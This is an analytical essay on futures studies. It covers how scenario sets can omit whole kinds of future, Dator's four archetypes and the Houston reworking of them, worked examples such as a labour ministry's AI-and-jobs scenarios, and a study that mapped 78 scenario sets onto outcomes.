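# Generic archetypes of the future as a check for missing kinds of AI scenario

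## Scenario sets and how a whole kind of future goes missing

Futures studies examines what might happen over the coming decades and how people can prepare for it. Its typical product is the scenario, a description of one possible future. Organisations from oil companies to defence ministries use scenarios to test their plans, but they rarely look at more than a handful. Most of what could happen therefore goes undescribed, and sometimes a whole kind of future is missing. For example, the economy might grow in every scenario, leaving out futures in which it fails.

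Lists of the basic kinds of future can help spot such a gap. The best-known list is by Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009) recalled collecting images of the future from company plans, laws, politicians' statements, science fiction, opinion polls and students, and sorting them into four piles: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. Anyone can sort a group of published scenarios into the same piles and see whether one stays empty. AI scenarios suit this check because they range from a somewhat better office tool to the end of humanity.

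### Four terms

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, trace the word to the film business. Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, needed a name for his invented stories, and the humorist Leo Rosten suggested "scenario", an old word for a screenplay. Definitions have multiplied since. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found more than two dozen and chose a simple one, in which a scenario describes a possible future state, tells how that state might come about, or does both.

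A **scenario** is a description of a possible future, with or without the path that leads to it. For example, the owners of a family bakery might write, "In ten years we have two new branches." They can write this without predicting that it will happen.

Suppose they write three scenarios. They have two new branches in the first, one in the second, and the same shop with a longer queue in the third. These form a **scenario set**, a group of scenarios that people publish together for one purpose and compare with each other. Spaniol and Rowland reviewed 77 definitions and concluded that scenarios come in sets whose members should differ in some meaningful way. Their word counts suggest that writers give little thought to this difference. Words for difference ("alternative", "different", "range") made up only 23 of the 378 relevant terms, the fewest of any group, while 100 placed the scenario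 in time. What counts as a meaningful difference remains largely open.

All three of the bakery's scenarios are about growth. Growth is an **archetype**, a broad class of futures that share a basic pattern of change, whatever their details. Closure would belong to a different archetype, whether the cause was a fire, a rent rise or a supermarket across the road. A **scenario family** consists of all the scenarios, in any set, that belong to one archetype or to a recognisable part of one. If the baker and the butcher next door each wrote a scenario about closing because of the rent, both scenarios would belong to the same family.

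### Two ways to build a set

The most common method crosses two uncertainties to get four scenarios. Pierre Wack developed it at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, and Bishop and colleagues describe it as the default, so dominant that most practitioners do not know of the alternatives. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that interpretations of it vary a good deal even within one school. A UK government worksheet, *Scenarios* (2024), lays out the steps for a workshop of a little over three hours. Participants start from at least ten uncertainties that an earlier session rated as both important and hard to predict. They restate each as a line between two opposite outcomes, divide the lines into two categories such as technological and social, and vote with sticky dots for the most significant line in each category. The two winners become the axes of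 a square. In the worksheet's example, one axis runs from a short pandemic to a long one, and the other from cross-border collaboration to nationalism and isolation. Each quarter of the square then gets a name and a story.

The other method, general morphological analysis, starts with more uncertainties and discards most of their combinations. Analysts list the uncertainties as columns, write several possible states under each, and combine one state from each column. Five columns of three states give 243 combinations, and seven columns of six give 279,936 (Ritchey, 2022, *General Morphological Analysis*). Nobody can read that many, so the analysts compare states two at a time and strike out every combination that contains an incompatible pair. Ritchey puts the usual reduction at 90% or even 99%. *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2018), a Norwegian defence study,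 describes threats to Norway by actor, goal, method and means, with four, four, eight and six states respectively. This gave 768 combinations but only 176 pairs to check. Twelve combinations remained, and the analysts grouped them into six classes, from strategic attack down to peacetime military operations. The two-axis square is a small case of the same procedure, with two columns of two states and usually nothing struck out.

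### How a class drops out

The simplest way to lose a class is to vary only one quantity. The bakery's owners varied the number of branches and held everything else fixed, so their scenarios could differ only in how well things went. Dator declines to call high, medium and low versions of one set of variables "alternative futures", and he says the same of sets of five or seven scenarios if the same variables underlie them all. He counts two futures as alternatives when they rest on different ideas of how the world works. Varying a single quantity can sometimes add a missing class without meeting that demanding standard. If the owners had let the number of branches fall to zero, their set would have included closure, but people who write slow, medium and fast versions seldom extend the scale that far.

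A second axis helps less than one might expect. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) illustrates the two-by-two grid with fast or slow adoption of technology on one axis and high or low social cohesion on the other. It describes the box with slow adoption and high cohesion as "a unified but technologically stagnant society". Such a society might have wanted the technology and failed to make it work, or it might have voted to keep it out. These are very different futures, but because they share a box, a workshop will probably write up one and never notice the other.

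The ends of an axis may also sit too close together. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) examines a published square about digital transformation by Bodrožić and Adler. One of its axes runs from laissez-faire policy to an active state that sets missions for the economy. The active end draws on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's idea of the state, which she has explicitly said is not socialism. The axis therefore covers only a short part of the range between free markets and central planning, and none of the square's four scenarios has a planned economy.

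Roth and colleagues then treat the ends of both axes as four separate yes-or-no features, which gives 16 combinations. The published square shows four of these, so they conclude that it omits 75% of its own scenarios. That figure is questionable because four of the 16 require policy to be laissez-faire and proactive at once, which Roth and colleagues defend with the case of an entrepreneurial state competing against private firms in a free market. The bigger problem is that all 16 combinations use the same four features, so a planned economy still has no scenario of its own. Their objection to the short axis does not depend on this calculation. They also propose a "null scenario", in which none of the chosen factors turns out to shape the future. This at least reminds planners that the factors were a choice.

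The usual instructions lead groups to choose less extreme ends for an axis. Roth and colleagues reproduce a textbook procedure from Wright and Cairns that requires each outcome to be extreme and yet "highly plausible". A group that has to agree on plausibility will tend to settle for ends that nobody in the room finds silly. Roth and colleagues also quote Chermack and Coons, who warn that group scenario work can turn into regression toward the mean.

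Morphological analysis avoids some of this, because it has room for more columns and for extreme states within them. Its weak point is the step where analysts reject pairs of states. Ritchey allows three grounds for rejecting a pair: the two states contradict each other, experience makes the pair look highly improbable, or the analysts rule it out on normative grounds, which Ritchey says they should do with care and label clearly. Only the first is a matter of logic. In the Norwegian study, the analysts could think of only one state, Russia, that might try to take military control of the whole country, and they judged that it lacked the capacity then and for the foreseeable future. They therefore removed every scenario of full occupation. They also assumed that overthrowing the government would require holding the territory, so they removed every scenario in which an attacker seeks regime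 change. None of the twelve combinations that survived includes regime change, which had figured in a quarter of the original 768.

The method does leave a record, so an outsider can find that decision and dispute it. A vote with sticky dots leaves an outsider much less to dispute. Johansen recommends rerunning the analysis with different assessments, and concedes that nobody can be certain of having covered every possible scenario.

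A study's scope can exclude a class of futures before the analysis begins. The Norwegian analysts asked mainly about challenges from outside the state, which largely ruled out a coup or civil war with domestic roots, however carefully they chose the columns. That is a reasonable division of labour for a defence ministry. Other exclusions have more to do with what clients are comfortable considering. Dator writes that for most of his career people did not want to consider collapse, least of all the collapse of their own organisation or community, and that even futurists who worked with similar lists left it out because clients disliked it. The financial crisis of 2008 changed that for some.

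### Three speeds of AI and jobs

In an invented example, a labour ministry publishes three scenarios for AI and jobs in 2040. AI does a tenth of today's office work in Slow, a quarter in Medium and half in Fast. In all three, firms buy the software because it is profitable, output rises, people who lose a job retrain and find another, and taxes on the growing economy cover the cost of retraining. The scenarios differ in how many people need retraining at once, and so in the size of the ministry's budget.

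Sorting the three into Dator's classes takes little time:

| Class | In one line | In the ministry's set | A scenario that would belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | The economy and the present order keep expanding | Slow, Medium, Fast | Any of the three |
| Collapse | A society or system breaks down to a lower level or ends | Empty | Layoffs cut spending so far that firms, banks and the tax base fail together |
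| Discipline | Society gives up or limits growth for survival, fair distribution or chosen values | Empty | Parliament reserves teaching, nursing and clerical work for people and accepts lower output |
| Transformation | Technology changes human life, and perhaps humanity itself, into something new | Empty | Machines do nearly all paid work, and jobs no longer organise people's lives |

Fast is the most debatable scenario, because it affects half of all office work and a reader could reasonably classify it as transformation. But people in Fast still live on wages, and they still look for jobs and find them, with only more of the same turnover. In Slow, the software takes longer to spread, but nobody has chosen to hold AI back. That choice is what would make it a discipline scenario, which it might look like on a quick read.

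The ministry could try adding an axis for whether workers or owners get the gains. Crossing it with speed would produce four scenarios with much more politics in them, some unpleasant to live through. But in all four, the economy would still grow and people would still work for a living.

The set is still useful if the ministry wants to know how many retraining places to buy, because that question calls for varying speed. But the ministry can't use it to test whether an unemployment fund that depends on payroll contributions can survive, because the fund survives in all three scenarios.

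Three empty classes out of four is a striking result, but it is only as reliable as the list of classes and the sorting of scenarios into them. The list may be incomplete. Dator set aside what he calls "flat" images of the future, in which life hardly changes, as belonging to societies with little or no change. The ministry's set has no flat scenario either, such as one in which AI never gets good enough at office work to replace anyone, and a check against the four classes would not have revealed that gap.

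Different people may not agree on how to sort the same scenarios. The argument over Fast took a few sentences to settle, and Fast was a made-up scenario whose assumptions were easy to see. Published scenarios may be harder to sort because they run to many pages, and a single one may have an industry booming while the country around it collapses.

Whether an empty class matters can depend on the purpose of the study. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) separates scenario studies by whether their users need to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. There is little reason to include a collapse in a study of how to reach full employment by 2040, but leaving one out of a study of what can happen to jobs by then requires a good reason. Dator is stricter and holds that a set should always contain at least one example of each class.

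## Dator's four generic futures

In a conference keynote, *Manoa's images of the futures* (2017), Dator recalled that he first assumed computer models would let him predict the future accurately. Then he read other people's forecasts. Some foresaw a rich society in which new technology had replaced the old industries, and others foresaw ruin from overpopulation, pollution and depleted resources. Some wrote only about settling space, and others were optimistic about a fully automated world without work. Dator found that each forecast made sense if he accepted its premises and data, although many were incompatible with each other. He stopped looking for the right one and began to study the forecasts themselves. He calls them images of the future, meaning the ideas that people hold now about what lies ahead.

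Dator looked for images of the future even in the last chapters of books on other subjects, where the author asks what comes next. He also studied how other futurists organised such material before he settled on four groups. He writes that most images fit naturally into one group, though some seemed to overlap two or more.

The scheme probably first appeared in print in 1979. *Evolving Foresight Skills* (Stein, Ghantous and colleagues, 2025) lists in its timeline of the field a model of "images of social change" that Dator published in 1979 in an edited volume, *Perspectives on Cross-Cultural Psychology*. Clement Bezold, a futurist whom Dator mentored, wrote in the *Journal of Futures Studies* in 2009 that Dator had been compressing the range of futures into four archetypes for three decades, which fits that date.

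It is hard to judge how reliable the sorting is. Dator's 2009 paper doesn't count the images, list the documents or test whether a second reader would sort them the same way. *Alternative Futures for Forest-Based Nanomaterials* (Bengston, Dator and colleagues, 2016) describes the four classes as the result of "intensive empirical research", but cites only the 2009 paper for this. Dator was more modest in a 1998 article, quoted at length in the Institute for the Future's blog post *A Methodological Interlude*. He admitted there that any set of categories does violence to the richness of the images, and that other futurists had come up with different categories.

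### What belongs in each class

In **continued growth**, people, institutions and technologies develop to keep the economy growing. Dator calls this the official view of all modern governments, educational systems and organisations, and by far the most common of the four. Bengston and colleagues describe it as mostly the same as the present, but with more of everything, and people treat problems as opportunities for further growth. Where the economy has stagnated or declined, Dator speaks of "renewed economic growth", so a plan to revive a dying mill town also belongs in this class.

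**Collapse** is a fall to a lower stage of development or to extinction. It can have any cause, and Dator's examples include economic failure, pandemics, moral decline, foreign invasion and meteors. The class covers communities and organisations, which vanish every day, as well as the whole world. A bad year does not count if the old order survives it. Collapse need not mean misery. Dator points out that many people would welcome an end to the "economic rat-race", and his later writings add "new beginnings" to the name.

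In **discipline**, people give up or limit growth. Some supporters think growth is undesirable because it destroys places and ways of life that matter more than new possessions. Others accept that growth might be good, given how much poverty there is, but think a finite planet cannot sustain it. Both groups would turn the economy toward survival and fair distribution, and many of them would also organise life around a set of fundamental values. Dator's examples include love of the land, Christian charity and Juche, the North Korean ideology of self-reliance.

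In the 2017 keynote, Dator says that discipline overwhelmingly means voluntary obedience to a higher cause, though force might be necessary in some circumstances. It is therefore less like dictatorship than that last example suggests. Dator's model is the Science Council of Canada, which for a short time in the late 1970s tried to turn a "consumer society" into a "conserver society". Bengston and colleagues note that a disciplined society need not be sustainable, so discipline is not simply another word for environmentalism.

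Discipline differs from collapse in how people respond when growth fails. Dator allows that growth may end whether people like it or not, as cheap energy runs out. A society that then rations fuel and shares it fairly fits discipline, while one that breaks down over the shortage fits collapse.

**Transformation** has the most demanding definition. Technology changes all life, including humanity, into a new "posthuman" form on an entirely artificial Earth, and intelligent life spreads into the solar system and beyond. Faster trains and better medicine would not be enough. The 1998 article, as IFTF quotes it, also allowed a "high spirit" variety, in which the change comes through belief instead of machines. This variety resembles discipline, which can also centre life on a creed. The difference, according to the article, is that a disciplined society usually returns to values its members consider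 ancient, natural or God-given, whereas transformation produces new forms of belief and behaviour.

Dator names robotics and artificial intelligence first among the transforming technologies. In the keynote's version of this future, machines have taken over nearly all manual and mental work, and people enjoy "full unemployment". But AI and robots also appear in continued-growth and collapse futures, so their presence does not settle a scenario's class. Bengston and colleagues wrote a continued-growth scenario for 2050 in which AI is one of several technologies that open new avenues for economic growth. Dator's 2009 reading list includes Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under transformation, and Bill Joy's essay "Why the future doesn't need us", a warning about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, under collapse. Some authors on the list also appear in more than one class,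 such as the American politician Newt Gingrich, who has one book under continued growth and another under discipline.

Two kinds of image fit none of the four futures. One is the belief that the future is in God's hands and that nobody can know or steer it. Dator concedes that this may be true. It would be hard to classify anyway, because a person who holds this belief has not said whether the economy will grow or fail.

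The other is the "flat" image of an unchanging life. Dator thinks this was a reasonable expectation for thousands of years but may be dangerous now. He expects unsettling change to continue until either catastrophe or deliberate policy stops it. On that view, a flat future could arrive only through collapse or discipline, so it would hardly need its own class. The argument leaves out a third route, in which change slows because new inventions stop coming or stop making much difference.

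### The rules of use

Dator designed the four futures for workshops in which a community or organisation decides what it wants to become. Participants consider them in the fourth of seven steps, after discussing the group's past, its present and the trends ahead, and before describing the future they would prefer. The four futures are meant to break the habit, which most people show when first asked about the future, of describing a continuation of the present. People do not want to plan for trouble when times are good, and they ridicule anything hopeful when times are bad.

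Each group in the workshop therefore gets one future and has to imagine living in it. Participants must not argue about whether it will happen, and must make the best of it, as they do with the present. They discuss what most people would do all day, which of today's worries would have gone and which new ones would have replaced them. After this discussion, they judge how probable and how desirable that future is, and list five things to do now to bring about its good parts and five to prevent the bad. In August 2006, a project on Hawaii in 2050 did this with over 500 residents. Jake Dunagan, Stuart Candy and others had fitted out four rooms with sounds, objects and "representatives from the future", and each resident spent 45 minutes in one future and then 45 in another.

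Dator wants every set of scenarios to include all four classes, because a group that never considers a class has no chance to test its assumptions against it. A set may include more than one scenario from the same class. Dator rejects the labels "best case", "worst case" and "most likely". He argues that every future has good and bad features, and that even a disaster benefits some people, such as the lawyers, doctors and police officers who make a living from other people's misfortunes. However, Bezold's Institute for Alternative Futures, which Dator co-founded, begins its sets with a "most likely" scenario, which usually resembles continued growth.

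Dator's most demanding rule is that alternative futures must rest on different ideas of how the world works. In the 2009 paper's philosophical terms, the classes differ in cosmology, in epistemology (what counts as knowledge) and often in deontology (what people ought to do). The 2017 keynote adds that they are not optimistic and pessimistic versions of one story, or positions for and against technology.

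Bengston and colleagues list the forces that drive change, such as population, energy and technology, and give each force a different value in each class of scenario. This seems to conflict with Dator's refusal to count high, medium and low versions as alternatives, but the scenarios also differ in whether trouble stimulates an economy or breaks it. In the 2050 growth scenario, climate change has reached the high end of past projections and the sea has risen fast. Entrepreneurs respond with huge sea walls, floating towns and settlements on the ocean floor, and the economy booms. In a collapse scenario from Dator's 2009 paper, rising seas help to bring on a long depression. Slow, medium and fast versions of sea-level rise would not show this difference.

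### Five futures for space

The 2009 paper includes a set of five futures that Dator used with students at the International Space University in Strasbourg. He says the first two are both variations on continued growth. He does not label the other three individually, but he requires all four classes to appear, and the definitions leave little doubt about which class each future belongs to.

| Future | Class | Reason | Strongest alternative |
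|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The United States dominates the world by military might and deals only with nations that serve its interests | Continued growth | American power keeps expanding | Discipline: the state severely restricts rights and stresses common values from the Bible |
| 2. Transnational corporations run huge regions, with more wealth than ever and a gigantic underclass | Continued growth | More people are well off than at any time before | Transformation: the old nation-states have gone |
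| 3. Terrorism, the war on it and environmental change bring a long worldwide depression | Collapse | The economy and public order break down | Continued growth, but only for the rich in their walled cities |
| 4. After a short dark age, the world is a loose web of self-sufficient communities | Discipline | Many live by a chosen belief, and they trade only to keep good relations | Collapse: the old order fell first |
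| 5. Artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work | Transformation | Humans are one intelligence among many, and the old political and economic systems no longer matter much | Continued growth: production is endless |

Future 1 is the hardest to place. Its description doesn't mention rising output, and a society that restricts individual rights in the name of biblical values looks a lot like discipline. Dator presumably classed it as continued growth because an existing power goes on expanding within a recognisable world order. A reader who hadn't seen his label could easily have chosen a different class. The set would still have covered all four classes, because Future 2 is also continued growth.

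Future 4 raises a different problem because it starts with a dark age, which is a collapse, and ends as a discipline scenario. If Dator had sorted the futures by their path, the set would contain no discipline scenario, which would break his own rule. He must have sorted them by the condition in which people end up living.

The exercise is about the future of space, but its five descriptions cover only society on Earth. The students had to work out what would become of space exploration in each.

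### Deductive forecasting

Dator calls this procedure "deductive forecasting". The forecaster picks any subject, learns its history and present condition, and asks what it would be like in each of the four societies. His example in the 1998 article was the family, which would have different characteristics under continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. He has applied the four futures to many other subjects. The publication list of the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies, his base at the university, includes works on state courts, university campuses, the YMCA and tourism, and a 2008 presentation on the alternative futures of human and artificial intelligence.

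The same procedure works for the family bakery. Under continued growth, it opens new branches. Under collapse, the lorries that supplied the supermarket have stopped running, and the bakery does well if it has a wood-fired oven and knows a miller. Under discipline, the town allows one baker per neighbourhood and closes every shop on Sundays. Under transformation, a machine in each kitchen assembles bread from raw molecules, so the bakery may close and the family may bake only for pleasure, if people still need food. The bakery's fortunes can differ from those of the society around it.

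Bengston and colleagues applied the method thoroughly to the future of materials made from tiny particles of wood. The team consisted of two social scientists at the US Forest Service and two futurists from Hawaii, one of them Dator. They began with a theory of social change that treats technology as the main cause. They then traced how the driving forces had shaped American forestry since the Forest Service began in 1905, described forestry's present state and reviewed what others had written about its future. They wrote the four scenarios only after projecting the trends and looking for emerging issues, meaning new developments that might interrupt those trends. The work took from September 2014 to July 2015 and completed eight steps of a longer sequence, which goes on to choosing a preferred future, planning for it and eventually repeating the study.

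Bengston and colleagues limit invention with two rules: every element of a scenario must be either the projected trend of a driving force or an emerging issue, and each detail needs a research paper or other evidence behind it. Even so, they acknowledge that many details result from the futurist's choices. The method is therefore only loosely "deductive". For example, nothing in the definition of discipline requires shops to close on Sundays, and another forecaster could have the town ration flour instead. The method makes the forecaster write something for every class, including those they would not otherwise have thought of, but it does not guarantee that the result is the most important future in that class.

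### Images and outcomes

Writers on the four classes often conflate the claim that the classes sort the images people hold with the claim that they sort what can happen. Candy's dissertation *The Futures of Everyday Life*, which Dator supervised, offers a way to separate the two. Candy pictures what can happen as a cone that starts at the present and widens with time, because more becomes possible further ahead. On this account, the future itself does not exist, but people's ideas and images of it do, and they strongly affect what people do now.

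Dator's collection is evidence about images of the future, so it cannot establish that the four classes cover the whole cone of possible futures. Something may happen that nobody has imagined. The classes can also include images of impossible things. Dator's transforming technologies include teleportation, which would belong under transformation even if it were physically impossible. A survey of beliefs can fairly leave out the flat future, since few people in a fast-changing society may believe in it, but it could still happen. Candy notes that the cone leaves room for long periods of relative calm.

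Dator moves between claims about images of the future and claims about events. His view that all four futures are equally probable in the long run is about events, and no survey of images could support it. In the 2017 keynote, he says that the four images have existed throughout history, then describes countries as having lived through them. In his account, some have had 200 years of fairly steady growth with episodes of the other three, while others have had long periods of collapse or discipline. He also calls the images mutually exclusive, which may be true of them as complete pictures of the future, but a country can evidently go through several in turn.

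Dator's use of the term "transformation" is not consistent. His examples of quickly transformed countries are Japan, Finland, Singapore, South Korea and China. None of them produced posthumans, so by the 2009 definition their rise would count as very successful continued growth. Anyone sorting events into the four classes has to decide which of these two standards to apply. The choice matters for AI because many scenarios describe rapid economic change that leaves human beings much as they are.

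Dator's forecasts about energy and the environment are a further reason to distinguish how common an image of the future is from whether that future is possible. In *Four images of the future*, an article from a 2013 address, he argued that all thinking about the future must now take account of shifts in energy, the economy, the environment and government. In *"New beginnings" within a new normal for the four futures* (2014), he declared that the period of cheap energy, a benign environment, effective government and continued economic growth was over. If he is right, continued growth in its familiar form is no longer possible. It is still one of the four generic futures because it remains the most common image of the future.

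An empty class in a scenario set therefore shows only that the set omits a kind of future that some people expect, want or fear. Judging whether that future could come about requires evidence about the world. The omission can matter even if that future could not come about, because people act on what they expect and want. If teachers and nurses want parliament to reserve their work for human beings, they may strike or vote for it. A labour ministry planning for AI would have to deal with them even if it were sure that the law would never pass.

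## The four classes redefined as patterns of change

Dator's classes describe whole societies, so they are hard to apply to narrower questions. For example, a scenario about a posthuman Earth is of little use to a hotel chain planning its next ten years. Futurists at the University of Houston therefore rewrote the classes. One of them, Andy Hines, explains in a blog post that they "genericized" Dator's stories into patterns of change that can fit any topic. *Evolution of framework foresight* (Hines, 2020) reports that the rewritten classes had become part of Houston's standard project method. Hines was still explaining them to practitioners in November 2026.

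The Houston approach treats the topic as a system, which Hines defines loosely as the way people do things or the established rules of the game. The system can be as broad as AI or as narrow as electric bicycles. The **Houston archetypes** are four things that can happen to it:

- **Baseline:** present trends continue without a major disturbance. Hines jokes that this is the most unlikely future, since it has no big surprises.
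- **Collapse:** the system sinks into dysfunction and stays there.
- **New equilibrium:** something threatens the system, and the people who hold power in it compromise to preserve its essentials. Hines's usual example is the bank bailouts of the Great Recession.
- **Transformation:** nobody can save the old system, and one with new rules replaces it.

| Dator's class | Houston class | What changes |
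|---|---|---|
| Continued growth: the economy and the present order keep expanding | Baseline: present trends continue | The trend no longer has to be growth |
| Collapse: a society or system breaks down to a lower level or ends | Collapse: the system is stuck in dysfunction | Lasting stagnation or recession is enough |
| Discipline: society gives up or limits growth for survival, fair distribution or chosen values | New equilibrium: people compromise to save the existing system | The aim is to preserve the system, whatever its values |
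| Transformation: technology changes human life, and perhaps humanity itself | Transformation: a new system with new rules replaces the old one | Any cause will do, and human beings can stay as they are |

The Houston version makes it much easier for a change to qualify as transformation. For example, it counts the replacement of horses by cars in American transport, which took several decades, as a transformation. Under Dator's 2009 definition, this was continued growth. The Houston version also settles Dator's awkward example of South Korea, which counts as a transformation because its economy came to run on new rules.

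Collapse also becomes a broader class. In Hines's comparison of the two versions, it does not imply an apocalypse, and recession "as the norm" qualifies. The flat future, which Dator set aside, could therefore fit here. A Houston analyst could call it collapse if a growing economy stopped growing for good, even if most people remained comfortable. The same conditions would be the baseline if the economy had already been flat for decades.

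### From discipline to new equilibrium

The third class changes most. People in a disciplined society have decided that something matters more than growth, whereas people in a new equilibrium may want growth back as soon as possible. For example, the governments that rescued the banks were not trying to make do with a smaller banking sector.

Hines thinks Dator's description of discipline sounds more like transformation than new equilibrium, because a society that reorganises itself around a creed has changed its rules. He adds that a milder discipline scenario could leave the existing system in place. *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons* (Hines, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) calls discipline one of two types of transformation that Dator proposed, although Dator lists it as a separate class. In the Houston version, a discipline scenario can therefore count as either new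 equilibrium or transformation, depending on how much of the old system is left.

Other organisations have blurred the label further. The Institute for the Future calls the third class "constraint", and *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being* (Streit, Felknor and colleagues, 2021) uses "constraint" as another name for new equilibrium. UNDP's example of a new equilibrium is much closer to discipline than a bank bailout is. In it, governments impose stricter rules on migration to the cities and on the use of scarce resources, which somewhat reduces freedom and innovation.

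An invented moratorium shows how differently the two versions can classify the same event. Suppose a country bans driverless lorries for ten years. In Dator's version, the class depends mainly on the reason for the ban. If voters accept higher freight prices because they value drivers' jobs and human control of the roads, the ban belongs under discipline. The best alternative label is continued growth, because one ban hardly makes a disciplined society if the rest of the economy expands as before. If the ban is only meant to give engineers time to make the lorries safe, so that firms can sell more of them later, continued growth is the better label.

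In the Houston version, the motive matters less, but the analyst has to decide which system to classify. For road haulage, the ban produces a new equilibrium, because driverless lorries threatened the industry and parliament gave up some efficiency to keep haulage drivers and firms in business. The next best fit is transformation, which would apply if parliament had also moved most freight to a public railway. For the companies that make driverless lorries, the same ban could well be a collapse.

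Hines concedes that telling a compromise from a real change of system is "a subjective thing", and suggests listening to how leaders talk. During the Great Recession, officials spoke of preventing the system from failing. At Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference on the world's monetary order, leaders said they were there to rewrite the rules. This test is useful but imperfect, since politicians may change much more or less than they announce.

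Whether a class looks empty can depend on which version of the classes is used. A set of AI scenarios that includes one in which the government rescues failing AI companies has a new equilibrium. The set may still have no scenario in which anyone chooses not to use AI that is available to them, and a check against the Houston classes would not reveal this.

### Bezold's aspirational futures

Clement Bezold adapted Dator's classes differently at the Institute for Alternative Futures. His chapter in *The Knowledge Base of Futures Studies 2020* (2020) describes three archetypes: expectable, challenging and visionary. The expectable scenario comes first in the institute's sets. It is the "most likely" one and should include likely disruptions. The challenging scenario covers what could go wrong. The visionary scenario describes a future in which enough of the people involved have pursued ambitious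 aims and succeeded, including how they did it. A fourth scenario usually describes a different visionary outcome or another way to reach one.

These archetypes classify futures by how likely and how welcome they are, so they can't replace a list of patterns of change. A village that gives up cars and a village that gets flying ones could both be visionary if the villagers wanted them. Bezold also says the challenging scenario should be moderately likely and should leave the organisation able to act, in contrast to Dator's collapse, which goes "over the cliff". Anyone who follows these instructions will normally choose to leave out collapse in Dator's sense.

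The method suits organisations that are choosing a goal. In 2012 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health charity, discussed four such scenarios at a symposium. The last, "A Culture of Health", imagined communities that made healthy living easier for everyone. Two years later the foundation made building a Culture of Health its vision.

### Four futures for workplace safety

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health used the Houston classes to ask how the future might affect its work (Felknor, Streit and colleagues, 2023, *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health*). Staff collected over 240 signs of change, condensed them to 119 and identified eight driving forces, such as advanced technology, data security and the virtual workplace. They then split into four groups, each of which drafted a story of 400 to 600 words based on one class.

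In the baseline story, *Boundaries Continue to Blur*, more people work remotely and employers use more software to monitor them. In the collapse story, *The Perfect Storm*, public services have weakened, automation has left many people without work, and some communities distrust AI so much that they use little technology. In the new equilibrium story, *Remote Controlled*, industries welcome advanced technology, but limits on energy use and a shortage of skills slow its adoption. In the transformation story, *One World Health*, AI and robots leave people only social and artisanal tasks and the job of coordinating AI. Workers who cannot adjust receive a basic income.

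The method guarantees a scenario for each of the four Houston classes, but if the same scenarios are sorted into Dator's classes, there is probably no discipline scenario. The only candidate is *Remote Controlled*, where regulators limit energy use. Employers there still want as much output as possible from people and machines together, so continued growth fits better. The communities that avoid technology in *The Perfect Storm* come closer to discipline, but they appear as a symptom of a society falling apart.

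Felknor and colleagues trace the four classes to decades of research in Hawaii and note that Houston adapted them. That research supports the adapted version less than this history suggests, because Dator sorted his images of the future by content, and nobody has shown that sorting them by Houston's patterns of change would also produce four groups.

### What became of 78 sets

When Houston's project teams and their clients arranged scenarios in time, the classes kept falling in the same order. Hines and five colleagues tested this pattern on old scenario sets, in the largest study of the Houston classes. They used the Three Horizons framework, in which the present system holds for roughly the next three to five years, a period of disruption follows about ten years out, and a new system comes after that. They expected the baseline to dominate the first horizon, collapse or new equilibrium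 the second, and transformation the third.

The team looked for scenario sets on the web, in five futures journals, in archives and in its teaching files. Hines added 21 from his own projects. An analyst then matched every scenario in a set with a class and rated the fit as high, medium or low. A single low rating excluded the whole set. One author checked all the entries for consistency. This process reduced more than 100 sets to 78.

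The analysts next judged how each set's domain (its topic) had changed since the scenarios were written. For example, a 2007 set about knowledge work had a baseline of virtual teams, a new equilibrium called "Socially-Centric Work" and a transformation called "Personalized Professions". The analysts judged that knowledge work had passed through all three by 2020.

Only 25 of the 78 sets had reached the final year they described, so Hines and colleagues report the results for these separately:

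| Where the domain ended | All 78 sets | The 25 that reached their final year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26 (33%) | 3 (12%) |
| Collapse | 22 (28%) | 7 (28%) |
| New equilibrium | 21 (27%) | 9 (36%) |
| Between collapse and new equilibrium | 2 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| Transformation | 7 (9%) | 5 (20%) |

The middle three rows make up the second horizon, with 58% of all the sets and 68% of those that had reached their final year. The team, which had hoped for more transformation, suggests that many domains had not had enough time, and that powerful interests and money already spent tend to keep old systems in place. Eleven more sets reached their final year by the end of 2025, so a repeat of the study would have 36 completed cases.

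The team had also expected collapse to be the usual route to transformation, but none of the seven transformed domains went through collapse alone. Five went through a new equilibrium, one took a path between the two, and demand for broadband went straight from baseline to transformation. Hines and colleagues take this as a challenge to the belief that big changes need a crisis, but they admit that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

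The 78 cases are weaker evidence for the overall order than they might seem. The method assumes that every domain starts in the baseline, so the first step could not have come out differently. The order of the later steps could be tested only in the seven domains that reached transformation.

### How far to trust the judgements

Hines and colleagues call their mapping subjective, expect others to disagree, and ask readers to assume that the team "did a fair enough job". They acknowledge that they searched only in English, found few old sets, and had no criteria for deciding when a domain had moved from one horizon to the next. They say they may have labelled some collapses as new equilibria and missed transformations that took a different form from the one in the scenarios. They assume that change moves in a broadly consistent direction, but accept that cyclical or more chaotic accounts may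 explain some domains better.

Some of the team's judgements are hard to reconcile. The team lists the hotel business as having gone from baseline to collapse between 2009 and 2020, but writes elsewhere in the article that the major hotel companies survived the arrival of Airbnb and operate much as they did before. The pandemic might explain the label, since it emptied hotels in 2020, but the team treats Covid as a shock that led to a new equilibrium. The team also wonders whether collapse has been "pretty rare" in history, although it assigned collapse to 22 of its 78 domains.

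The chemical industry appears in two sets. In the one Hines wrote for Dow Chemical, the industry reaches transformation by 2020. In the other, for Arizona Chemical, it reaches only a new equilibrium by 2021. Both judgements could be defensible, because the sets start in 2004 and 2011 and each measures change from its own starting year. But a reader would still get two different answers about whether the industry has been transformed.

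Eight of the 25 completed cases were Hines's own sets, and the team judged that four of them had reached transformation: chemicals, agriculture, knowledge work and broadband. Only one of the other 17 had, a set about South Africa's political future after apartheid. Single industries may change faster than countries and public services, or the analysts may have more readily recognised a transformation that a colleague had described in advance. Eight cases are too few to tell, and they make the 20% figure a weak guide to how often transformation happens.

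### The sets that did not fit

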